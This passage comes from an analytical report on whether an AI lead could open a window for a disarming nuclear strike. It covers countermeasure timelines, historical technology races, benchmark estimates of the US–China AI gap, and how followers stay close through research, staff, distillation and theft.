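| Same, but it works at half speed throughout | month 3 | 27 months |

Each extra month of lead helps the leader as much as an extra month the rival takes to put countermeasures in place. A state close behind in AI but slow to act can therefore be as exposed as one far behind that acts quickly. Pimpale's range for the build-out is two to five years. If countermeasures take 12 months, the leader would need a lead of more than one year for a two-year build-out and more than four years for a five-year one. If missile defence is the slowest part of the build-out and takes three years, the leader would need more than two. An 8-month lead would be enough for a two-year build-out only if the rival took over 16 months to respond.

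The same sum shows how fast a build-out Aschenbrenner has to assume. If countermeasures take 12 months, a one-year lead is enough only if the build-out takes less than two years, and a three-year lead is enough if it takes less than four. Most of Pimpale's range is under four years, so the two writers are closer than they first appear. With a three-month lead, the leader would have to finish within 15 months. That is faster than anything Pimpale expects, and would require either a much shorter build-out or a hacking attack that needed little new hardware.

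A rival that can see the leader building can start to respond before its own AI has caught up. In the table, noticing the work in month 3 instead of waiting until month 8 gives the leader five months less. Pimpale thinks that satellites carrying lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, would give the attacker away, since their main military use would be finding submarines. He also cites China's angry reaction when the United States placed THAAD, a missile-defence system, in South Korea. THAAD had an obvious use against North Korea, but China objected that it might help to tell Chinese decoys from real warheads.

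Software can improve without any such sign. Pimpale suggests that the United States might secretly adapt the Starlink internet satellites to pick up radar reflections from the sea. If the build-out stayed hidden and the rival began to respond only once it was complete, the window would last as long as the countermeasures took, however small the lead. But secrecy works less well against a close follower. Once its own AI had caught up, the follower could work out what such a system might do and take precautions, even without evidence that anyone was building it.

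Delaney sees a similar tension for an American attempt to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If AI improved very fast, it might catch China off guard, and if it improved very slowly, the United States might never gain the advantage. Between these extremes, if AI took off over months to years, he thinks China would probably have time to notice and respond. He says a sudden algorithmic breakthrough could still catch China unprepared, but that this would be surprising given how steady progress has been.

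A rival with weaker AI might notice the danger early and still respond slowly, as in the last two rows of the table. If it works at half speed only until month 8, it finishes in month 17.5, which is still earlier than if it had waited for better AI. If it works at half speed throughout, perhaps because it lacks the compute to make full use of its models, it does not finish until month 27. A leader with a two-year build-out would then have a three-month window. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts something like this second outcome, in which existing deterrents give a state time but one without a comparable AI base cannot use it quickly enough. Weaker AI would delay simple countermeasures such as netting much less.

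The condition is a simplification, since each side's work changes the other's timetable. If the rival builds more silos, the attacker needs more missiles and interceptors, which take longer to build. If the attacker learns to recognise decoys, the rival has to design better ones. Pimpale expects the leader to win this competition because its AI lets it develop each response faster. The leader also has to know that the window is open, which would mean comparing its own untested weapons with countermeasures that the rival was trying to hide. An error of a few months in either estimate would wipe out a two-month window.

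### How quickly a threatened state can respond

Countermeasure time varies widely with the measure. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites the US Navy's new Columbia-class missile submarine as an example of slow adaptation. Construction of the first boat began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If a new submarine were the only remedy, countermeasure time would be 11 years, more than twice Pimpale's longest build-out, and a window would open even between two states with equal AI. The paper warns that a state that adapts this slowly might be unable to stay ahead of new threats if AI speeds up science appreciably.

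Few states would have to rely on their slowest remedy, though. The relevant time is how long a state's quickest remedy takes to restore enough weapons for an unacceptable retaliation. To guard against a surprise attack in peacetime, a government could raise its alert level. For China, that would mean mounting stored warheads, dispersing mobile launchers and sending more submarines to sea, much of which it could do within weeks.

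Protecting those launchers from satellites takes longer, but Pimpale thinks a state could take the most effective measures within a few months. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar much as the mesh in a microwave door blocks microwaves, and opaque fabric on top hides the launcher from cameras. He imagines a few hundred miles of covered road on remote government land, with decoy launchers also driving around. Ukraine already uses mesh tunnels against drones.

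These quick measures might not last. As the attacker's sensors improved, the state would need sealed tunnels and electric launchers that leave no exhaust trail. Pimpale compares this to the shelter network that the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s. Such a network is expensive and cannot move, so building one would turn a cheap mobile force back into fixed targets. Each mobile launcher also carries only one missile, which is easier to intercept than a submarine's full salvo. Netting might therefore restore deterrence against an attacker with good satellites, but not against one that also had strong missile defences.

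Goldstein and Salib describe steps that would shorten a state's countermeasure time, but they call such strategies extraordinarily dangerous because of the higher risk of accidental or rogue launches. A government that feared the assassination of its leader could give more people the authority to launch. A weaker state could also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile of nuclear weapons in some remote place, relying on the resulting climate disaster to deter the attacker. Missile defence would be useless against this threat because no missile would have to reach the attacker's territory.

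The most reassuring forecast for submarines comes from the analyst Tom Stefanick (2025), who argues that the technologies used to hunt missile submarines can also protect them, and that protection is very likely to improve faster than the threat. This is the reasoning behind the forecast of twenty safe years in section two. Because he assesses new and existing technologies, the forecast is less informative about a world where AI speeds up research many times over. Pimpale agrees that no state can find all of another's submarines today, but thinks windows of vulnerability could still emerge if an attacker fielded new sensors before the defender had time to redesign its patrols and boats.

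### Leads that states have held before

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and had a monopoly until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Those 49 months were longer than the three years at the top of Aschenbrenner's range, but the Americans did not use the monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union or its bomb programme. Winter-Levy explains that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and that they did not want another war or a reputation as aggressors. They also had few bombs for much of the period. The monopoly did not guarantee them political control either, since Moscow blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before it had a bomb.

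This history is evidence that a country with a lead may choose not to strike. It is weaker evidence of what a lead would let that country do to a nuclear-armed rival, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to destroy before 1949. The years after the monopoly are a better comparison. Pimpale describes a brief window in the 1950s when the United States had nuclear primacy, the ability to strike first without suffering devastating retaliation. The Soviet Union had caught up with the technology but still had too few weapons that could survive an attack and reach America.

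China took longer to close that gap. It tested a bomb in 1964, and Wu Riqiang's dates (see section two) imply that it needed another ten to twenty years to gain a credible ability to retaliate. During that time two much stronger states could have tried to disarm China, and neither did. The delay counts against the near-parity argument, because it shows that a state can match its rivals' key technology many years before it has a survivable force. The analogy with today is imperfect, though, because China was then building its deterrent from nothing, whereas it would now be modifying one that already includes mobile launchers, submarines and hundreds of silos.

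Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a table of strategically important technology races from the last century, many of them between the United States and the Soviet Union. The gaps below come from the dates of the events themselves.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
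| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 23 days |
| Missiles with several independently aimed warheads in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, mid-1970s | about 5 years |

The length of the American lead in the hydrogen bomb depends on what counts as the same technology. The Soviet Union tested a less powerful design in 1953 and did not test a true counterpart to the American device until November 1955, which would make the lead three years. Comparisons between AI models have the same problem when a follower matches the leader on some tasks but not others.

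The short leads ended before either side could have done much with them. A country that put a satellite in orbit four months early won prestige and alarmed its rival, but could not have fielded a new arsenal in that time. The five-year lead in multiple warheads was long enough to matter militarily, because each American missile could threaten several Soviet silos. It still did not give the United States a disarming capability, since the Soviet Union had missiles at sea and could launch its land-based ones on warning. The table covers only technologies that both sides pursued, so it leaves out cases in which the rival never caught up.

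The longest lead concerned submarines, and historians disagree about how close it brought the United States to a disarming strike. Winter-Levy draws on work by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green for the view, given in section one, that the American advantage was real but never sufficient. Long and Green's own emphasis is different. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* argues that the United States had important and under-appreciated success in tracking both submarines and mobile missiles, during and after the Cold War, and that second-strike forces have been "far more vulnerable than most analysts are willing to credit". A review of their article for the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF quotes them as saying that the country invested massive resources in intelligence for a first strike. The advantage took decades of deliberate work and far more than a single invention.

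*Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015), a blog post, excerpts a history that describes a time when American submarines secretly followed most of the Soviet Yankee-class missile boats and could have sunk them before they fired. The advantage depended on Soviet submarines staying noisy and patrolling in the open ocean, and on their crews not realising how often they were followed. All three conditions eventually failed. The Soviet Union built quieter boats and kept more of them near home, where its own ships and aircraft could protect them. It also learned a good deal from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who spied for Moscow and had access to highly classified material about submarines.

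Even at its best, the tracking covered only the Soviet submarines. Destroying most of them would have left the land-based missiles, which the Soviet Union could fire on warning. According to Pimpale, many people in Washington believed that the United States was again close to nuclear primacy in the 1980s, around the time of the secret MX study described in section two. But by then the Soviet submarines had become harder to follow.

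The United States found other uses for its advantage. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes how American naval plans in the 1980s explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines to put pressure on the Kremlin during a crisis or early in a global war. These plans were closer to damage limitation and coercion than to a disarming strike. A state that leads in AI might use a partial advantage in the same way, long before its lead was large enough for such a strike.

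American planners also misjudged how large their lead was. Until the late 1970s, they expected the US Navy to beat the Soviet one easily. New intelligence sources then convinced them that they would lose more submarines than they had thought, and they rewrote the war plan. They had made this mistake even though the US Navy had been watching the Soviet fleet at close range for more than a decade, which supports the Modern War Institute essay's warning that such leads are hard to assess.

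## How far apart American and Chinese AI models are

Published estimates of America's lead over China in AI range from about six weeks to about a year. Much of the spread comes from what each analyst chose to measure, and some from when they measured it. In most estimates that combine many kinds of test, the best public Chinese models are five to eight months behind the best American ones. That is far less than Pimpale's minimum of two years to build out a disarming capability. But these estimates describe how long China took to reach past levels of ability, and the argument about deterrence depends on how long it will take to reach the next one.

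### Looking back and looking forward

The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two gaps that people often confuse. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability, counted from the day the leader reached it. Analysts can calculate the backward-looking gap from past results, and it is usually what they mean by "the gap". The forward-looking gap is a forecast until the follower reaches that ability.

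Both are calendar leads, as section one defines the term, but for different levels of ability. Section three's condition is about the forward-looking lead.

A follower six months behind the leader will reach the leader's present score in six months only if both improve at the same speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a follower 7 points behind is where the leader was six months ago. If the follower gains only 10 points a year, it will need more than eight months to reach the leader's present score.

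Companies release models every few weeks or months, which makes both gaps hard to measure precisely. Suppose American companies release models scoring 100, 110 and 120 in months 0, 4 and 8, and a Chinese company releases one scoring 112 in month 9. The Chinese model is one month behind the nearest stronger American model and five months behind the nearest weaker one. A straight line between those two American models reaches 112 in month 4.8, which gives a gap of 4.2 months. If the next Chinese model arrives in month 15 and scores 120, China will have taken seven months to match the best American model from month 8, longer than any of the estimates available in month 9.

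Fitting a trend line through many releases, as scaling01 prefers to do, reduces this problem but can hide a real change of pace. Rankings still have this problem. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the third most capable model in the world in July and the ninth by mid-September. Kimi K3 had not changed, but American companies had released new models.

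The forward-looking gap can be much longer than the backward-looking gap. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners. scaling01 estimates the model's ECI score at 161 and extends the Chinese trend line, which reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement (with a 90 per cent range of about 9 to 14 months). Extending the trends of Moonshot and its competitor Z.ai separately gives a little under nine months. The backward-looking gap on the same index was only about five or six months.

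These forecasts assume that progress continues in straight lines, and the score for Mythos Preview is converted from Anthropic's own version of the index. But later events fit the forecasts fairly well. In December 2026, eight months after the announcement, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* still predicted that China would match the model "within months", and put China's best models six and a half months behind on the backward-looking measure.

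In the worked example in section three, a leader with a two-year build-out and an 8-month lead would have a window if its rival took more than 16 months over countermeasures. With an 11-month lead, it would have a window if the rival took more than 13 months.

### CAISI's estimate of eight months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model, the best Chinese one it had tested, was about eight months behind the frontier.

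CAISI used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in five domains, and scored the results by a method inspired by item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students. The method assigns each model an unknown ability, θ, and each task an unknown difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model has an even chance when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best explain the results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, old and new. Because the method estimates difficulty as well as ability, it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

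On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means about 14 times the odds, so it would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance. V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

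DeepSeek's own tests suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI's results, given as the percentage of tasks solved, show where its assessment differs from DeepSeek's.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; private) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; not public) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
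| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |

On the last six benchmarks, all public, V4 Pro is within seven points of GPT-5.5 and beats Opus 4.6 on four. On the first three, it trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points. Either DeepSeek has tuned its model to well-known tests, or the model really is better at science and mathematics than at long programming and hacking tasks, or both. The mathematics tests can't show much of a gap because all three models score above 90 per cent on them.

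A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* called the tuning explanation the charitable one and offered a less charitable alternative, that the American government finds American models best on tests only it can run. That criticism is fair for PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, so outsiders can't check it. It is less fair for the evaluation as a whole, because the ARC Prize Foundation, a private body, holds the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and the hacking benchmark is public. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

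The weighting is more open to question. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, counted as much as all three mathematics tests together. Another evaluator could reasonably give mathematics and science more weight and find a gap of well under eight months. The method also reduces each model to one number, which describes V4 Pro less well than it would a model that is about equally good at everything. CAISI also had to estimate V4 Pro's hacking score from a sample of the tasks.

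CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the overall gap at about six months, two months less than its previous estimate. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025. But the published results for GLM-5.2 include no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had been far behind, and GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench (42 per cent against 44). Some of the narrowing may therefore come from the change of tests.

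Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Opus 4.8. Small choices in testing also affect the results. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommended. Without it, the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower, a larger difference than the gap between the leading models on those tests.

In an earlier evaluation in 2025, CAISI also found DeepSeek's models behind American ones. In November of that year, CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model up to then, but still behind.

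### Averages over several years

CAISI judged one model at a time, whereas Epoch AI has compared the best American and Chinese models continuously since 2023. Every model to top Epoch's index in that time has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch and CAISI use related methods but different sets of tests, so their rough agreement is some evidence that neither figure is merely a result of which tests were chosen.

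Epoch also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. It once put the open-weight lag at three months, and later found an average of four months since January 2026, with a gap of 8 ECI points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months, not four. One likely reason for the difference is that a big American release widens the gap in points at once, while the lag in months compares an open model with older closed ones.

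The open-weight lag is also an imperfect proxy for the Chinese lag. The leading open models have lately been Chinese, but some American companies publish weights too, and a strong open American model would shrink the open-weight lag without bringing China any closer.

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes another estimate, by the non-profit Mozilla. Mozilla used data from METR, a research group that scores models by the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that they can complete with a 50% success rate. It found that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones in September 2026 but were improving faster, doubling their task length every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models.

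If those speeds held, the forward-looking gap would be shorter than the backward-looking one, the reverse of what scaling01 finds on the ECI. Closed models complete 0.8 of a doubling in 4.4 months, while open models would need only about three months to do the same. Open models would catch up in less than a year. One reason to doubt this projection is that Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. A stronger reason is that small errors in either doubling time would move the catch-up date by years or mean that open models never catch up.

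### Hacking tests

Of the skills that public tests measure, hacking is the closest to the military question, because attacking a rival's command network is one of the routes to a disarming strike described in section two. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skill since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

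The range comes from two kinds of test. In the first, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, from problems for a novice with some technical background to ones that need a decade of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the second, AISI put models in simulated company networks, where they had to carry out a long attack unaided. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

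AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. It also did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other skills. Its broader trends report, which covers all kinds of ability and uses other organisations' data, puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

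Kimi K3 came out just after those tests. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten tries, while two American models finished it six and seven times.

On another test, models had to exploit known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models achieved the most serious result, running code of their own choosing on the target, in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. A model can therefore trail by only a few months on average and still be unable to do one particular thing, which matters a good deal if an attack on a military network requires it.

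Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did not close the gap. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of hacking ability.

### Why the estimates disagree

Several people estimated Kimi K3's lag within weeks of its release, and their estimates show how much the answer depends on the measure. Some used the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. The machine-learning engineer Sebastian Raschka tracks open models with an early edition of that company's tests, so that later changes to the tests don't distort the comparison. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports his results. The other figures below are scaling01's.

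| Measure | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, fitted trends | 2.9 months |
| Raschka's tracker | 3.1 months (95 days) |
| ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, fitted trends | 6.1 months |

The choice of tests explains most of the difference. According to scaling01, 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index comes from short programming problems and agent tasks, in which a model acts over several steps. The ECI includes very hard mathematics, on which Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model then seven months old. scaling01 therefore treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a better measure of general ability. scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's provisional ECI score from Epoch's first results and Moonshot's own, with a 90 per cent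 range of about 154 to 158.

Raschka's method tends to give short lags. He looks for the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as the open one, which in the earlier example gives one month instead of five. But he also counts from the day the weights appear, and Moonshot had planned to publish them up to 11 days after announcing the model.

Developers choose which test results to publish. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking or biology. Developers also have money at stake. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* notes that scores on the well-known indexes directly affect Z.ai's share price. Trying to do well on public tests makes them a less reliable guide to anything beyond the tests themselves, though it isn't cheating.

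Leads stated as percentages cause more confusion than leads stated in months. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 put the American lead at 2.7 per cent and described the gap as "effectively closed". That figure comes from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, and the best models have about 1,500 points. A 2.7 per cent lead is therefore about 40 points, which means that voters would prefer the leading American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

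The percentage has no fixed meaning, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, no vote would change, but the 2.7 per cent lead would shrink to 1.6. Voters also ask mostly everyday questions, which many models answer well. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had overtaken Opus 4.8 on Arena's text ranking, and suggested that America's lead of six to twelve months had collapsed. The hacking tests a week later showed that the ranking is a poor guide to how models perform on hard tasks.

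ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures may well reflect a real improvement in Chinese models, but converting them into a lead in months requires knowing how fast the leader was improving on the same scale.

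Changing an index's tests can shift scores by more than the gap between American and Chinese models. In August, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Artificial Analysis then changed its tests, and in November Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

### The newest models and the American pauses

The latest comparisons show the same disagreement. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on the revised Artificial Analysis index in late November, against 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which puts the Chinese model 28 per cent behind. On the older edition of the tests, which Raschka uses, the same two models scored 368 and 337 in early December, a gap of 8 per cent. HeadTopics adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the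 closed frontier on its release and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag grew daily because no better open model had appeared.

Starting from Mozilla's estimate of three to six months, Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could grow to nine, mainly because China is losing access to chips and to the outputs of American models. On the evidence up to December, the gap in public models had stopped shrinking and may have begun to widen.

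American developers paused some of their training during 2026, but no measurement isolates how much this helped China, if at all. The pauses were short compared with the gap, and a lost month of training would show up only when a later model appeared or failed to appear. China made no visible gain, but this is weak evidence that pauses are harmless, because the squeeze on Chinese developers came at about the same time.

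ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that longer pauses would not necessarily lose the lead either, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American releases and would slow down too. The article considers limits on training and a rule that companies must hold finished models back for more testing. Limits on training would shrink the lead. Holding models back would probably preserve it, since American companies would still have the better models in private, but China would look closer on every measure that counts from public release dates.

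Governments may not act on the measured gap. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down safely, and nobody had a clear answer. She observes that China keeps scoring months behind in evaluations, yet the belief that it is catching up persists because people also count its strengths in electricity, talent and the spread of cheap models. A government might hurry if it wrongly believed its lead had vanished, and a rival might put its nuclear forces on higher alert if it wrongly believed it was far behind.

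### What a gap of months means in ability

Converting a lag in months into a difference in ability requires knowing the speed of progress. scaling01 puts the doubling time for the length of programming task that the best AI can complete at about four months, and Mozilla puts it at 5.5 months for closed models. If the lag is L months and the doubling time is D months, the leader can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the follower can. The 3-month column below is hypothetical and shows the effect of faster progress.

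| Lag | Doubling every 5.5 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| 7 months | 2.4 times | 3.4 times | 5 times |
| 8 months | 2.7 times | 4 times | 6.3 times |
| 11 months | 4 times | 6.7 times | 12.7 times |

When the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, the eight-month lag CAISI estimates means that the leader's AI can do tasks four times as long as the follower's. If the follower's AI can do four hours of work unaided, the leader's can do 16. A year later, both can do tasks eight times as long, 32 hours and 128 hours, so the difference has grown from 12 hours to 96 even though the lag is still eight months.

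Even so, four times the task length doesn't mean four times the scientific output or military power. A model that can work alone for two days may be only slightly more useful than one that can work for half a day if an engineer checks the work every few hours. It may be far more useful if the job takes two days and can't be divided. The conversion also assumes steady progress. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 went well beyond its earlier trends for hacking, but could not say whether a faster trend had begun. If one has, each month of lag now means a larger gap in capability than it did in 2025.

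### Unreleased models and military skill

Almost all these comparisons use models that the public can buy or download. Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it was announced. Counting from that date would lengthen scaling01's forward-looking gap from 11 months to about 12.5. ChinaTalk's article adds about two months to the usual six or seven because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

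Restricted models can be much better than public ones. When CAISI tested models on exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, GPT-5.5, the best publicly available American model tested, scored 41, and the restricted Mythos Preview scored 57. Chinese developers also hold models back, at least for a while. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability. The Chinese government or army could also have a stronger model that no company has announced, which public benchmarks would not detect, though this seems unlikely while Chinese developers are short of chips.

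None of the tests measures military skill directly. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) presents a Chinese translation of the most ambitious attempt to infer it, a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report puts China 3 to 12 months behind. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing software, leading Chinese models were within 5 to 10 points of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, and the report concludes that they could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning. Skill at fixing software is weak evidence for that conclusion. The report also notes that energy use and slow responses have kept the Chinese military from deploying such models widely.

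The skills needed for a disarming strike, such as finding hidden weapons and telling warheads from decoys, are more specialised. General models may help, but much of the relevant data is secret, and a country with a weaker general model could be better at finding submarines if it had more recordings of the other side's boats. An 8-month gap on public tests could therefore correspond to a lead of several years in tracking submarines, or to no lead at all.

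## How followers stay close: published research, distillation, staff and stolen weights

Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones partly because they do not have to discover everything for themselves. They read published research, learn from people who change jobs, and see from a rival's product that a method is worth trying. They also train their models on the outputs of American models, and Chinese intelligence agencies could try to steal a model. Companies and governments can restrict most of these channels, so whether the gap stays small depends partly on how secretive they become.

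### Published research and open models

Competitors can read a published paper on the day it appears. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI companies had published almost everything until a couple of years earlier, including the basic recipe of training a Transformer, a type of neural network, on vast amounts of internet text. He thought this explained why open models were fairly good. But the leading American companies had since stopped publishing their advances, and he expected the gaps between companies and between countries to grow much wider over the next couple of years.

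By the measurements in section four, the two countries have not drifted far apart in AI. One possible reason is that the secrets leaked, as Aschenbrenner feared. Another is that good researchers can rediscover them. A small gap is consistent with both explanations. The difference matters because a government can hope to stop leaks but not rediscovery.

Chinese companies have published a great deal, and they learn from one another. Willison (2025) quotes Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, as saying that some Chinese companies began building large models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many of them came close to the best open models in just six months. The best open models were still behind the closed American ones, so open publication can help a newcomer get close to the leading models quickly but not catch up with them.

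Open weights also help American developers. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* points out that a Western company may lawfully train on the outputs of a Chinese open model, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit training on the outputs of theirs. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* says the Chinese military already uses American open models. If American companies stopped publishing them, China would lose little of what keeps it close to the frontier, because the strongest American models are already closed.

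### Staff moves and the knowledge that something works

Pimpale thinks the leading AI companies are roughly level mainly because researchers often change employers and take secret knowledge with them. If governments came to treat AI methods as national secrets, he can imagine this exchange of knowledge ending and one country pulling ahead. His explanation fits the small gaps among American companies better than the small gap between the United States and China, because researchers can move between two companies in San Francisco far more easily than from San Francisco to Beijing.

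Aschenbrenner argues more directly that secrets reach China. He describes thousands of people with access to important methods, few background checks, and ideas simple enough to pass on in a short conversation. The public evidence is weaker. The Cipher Brief cites a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets, and a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of the company's designs. Neither case shows how much the information helped a Chinese model.

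Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a developer needs roughly a third as much compute each year to get the same result. At that rate, a follower would need about three times the leader's compute to match it if its algorithms were a year behind, and about twice the leader's compute if they were eight months behind. Leaked algorithmic secrets are therefore worth most to a country that is short of chips.

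Even perfect secrecy about a method would not hide that it works. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely available "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens the successful ones, but it kept the details secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek previewed a similar model on 20 November, 69 days later, and released R1 with its weights and a detailed paper on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1's debut. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored about 80 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition, level with o1.

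DeepSeek may have had more information than OpenAI's announcement provided. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. When R1 appeared, White House AI adviser David Sacks claimed there was "substantial evidence" DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs.

The main evidence against this explanation is an experiment in DeepSeek's paper. The company trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples of reasoning, and it scored about 71 per cent on the same competition. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, cites the experiment as proof that a developer can produce reasoning from scratch, though less efficiently. But R1-Zero started from a model that had already learned from a huge body of text, which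 may have included answers written by American models. The experiment makes it unlikely that DeepSeek needed OpenAI's hidden reasoning, but it does not prove that DeepSeek did not benefit from OpenAI's models.

The 130-day gap also slightly understates how far behind DeepSeek was, because OpenAI had already announced the stronger o3 by the time R1 matched o1. A company can delay this kind of learning only by hiding a new ability, which means giving up the income from selling it.

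### What Anthropic reported about distillation

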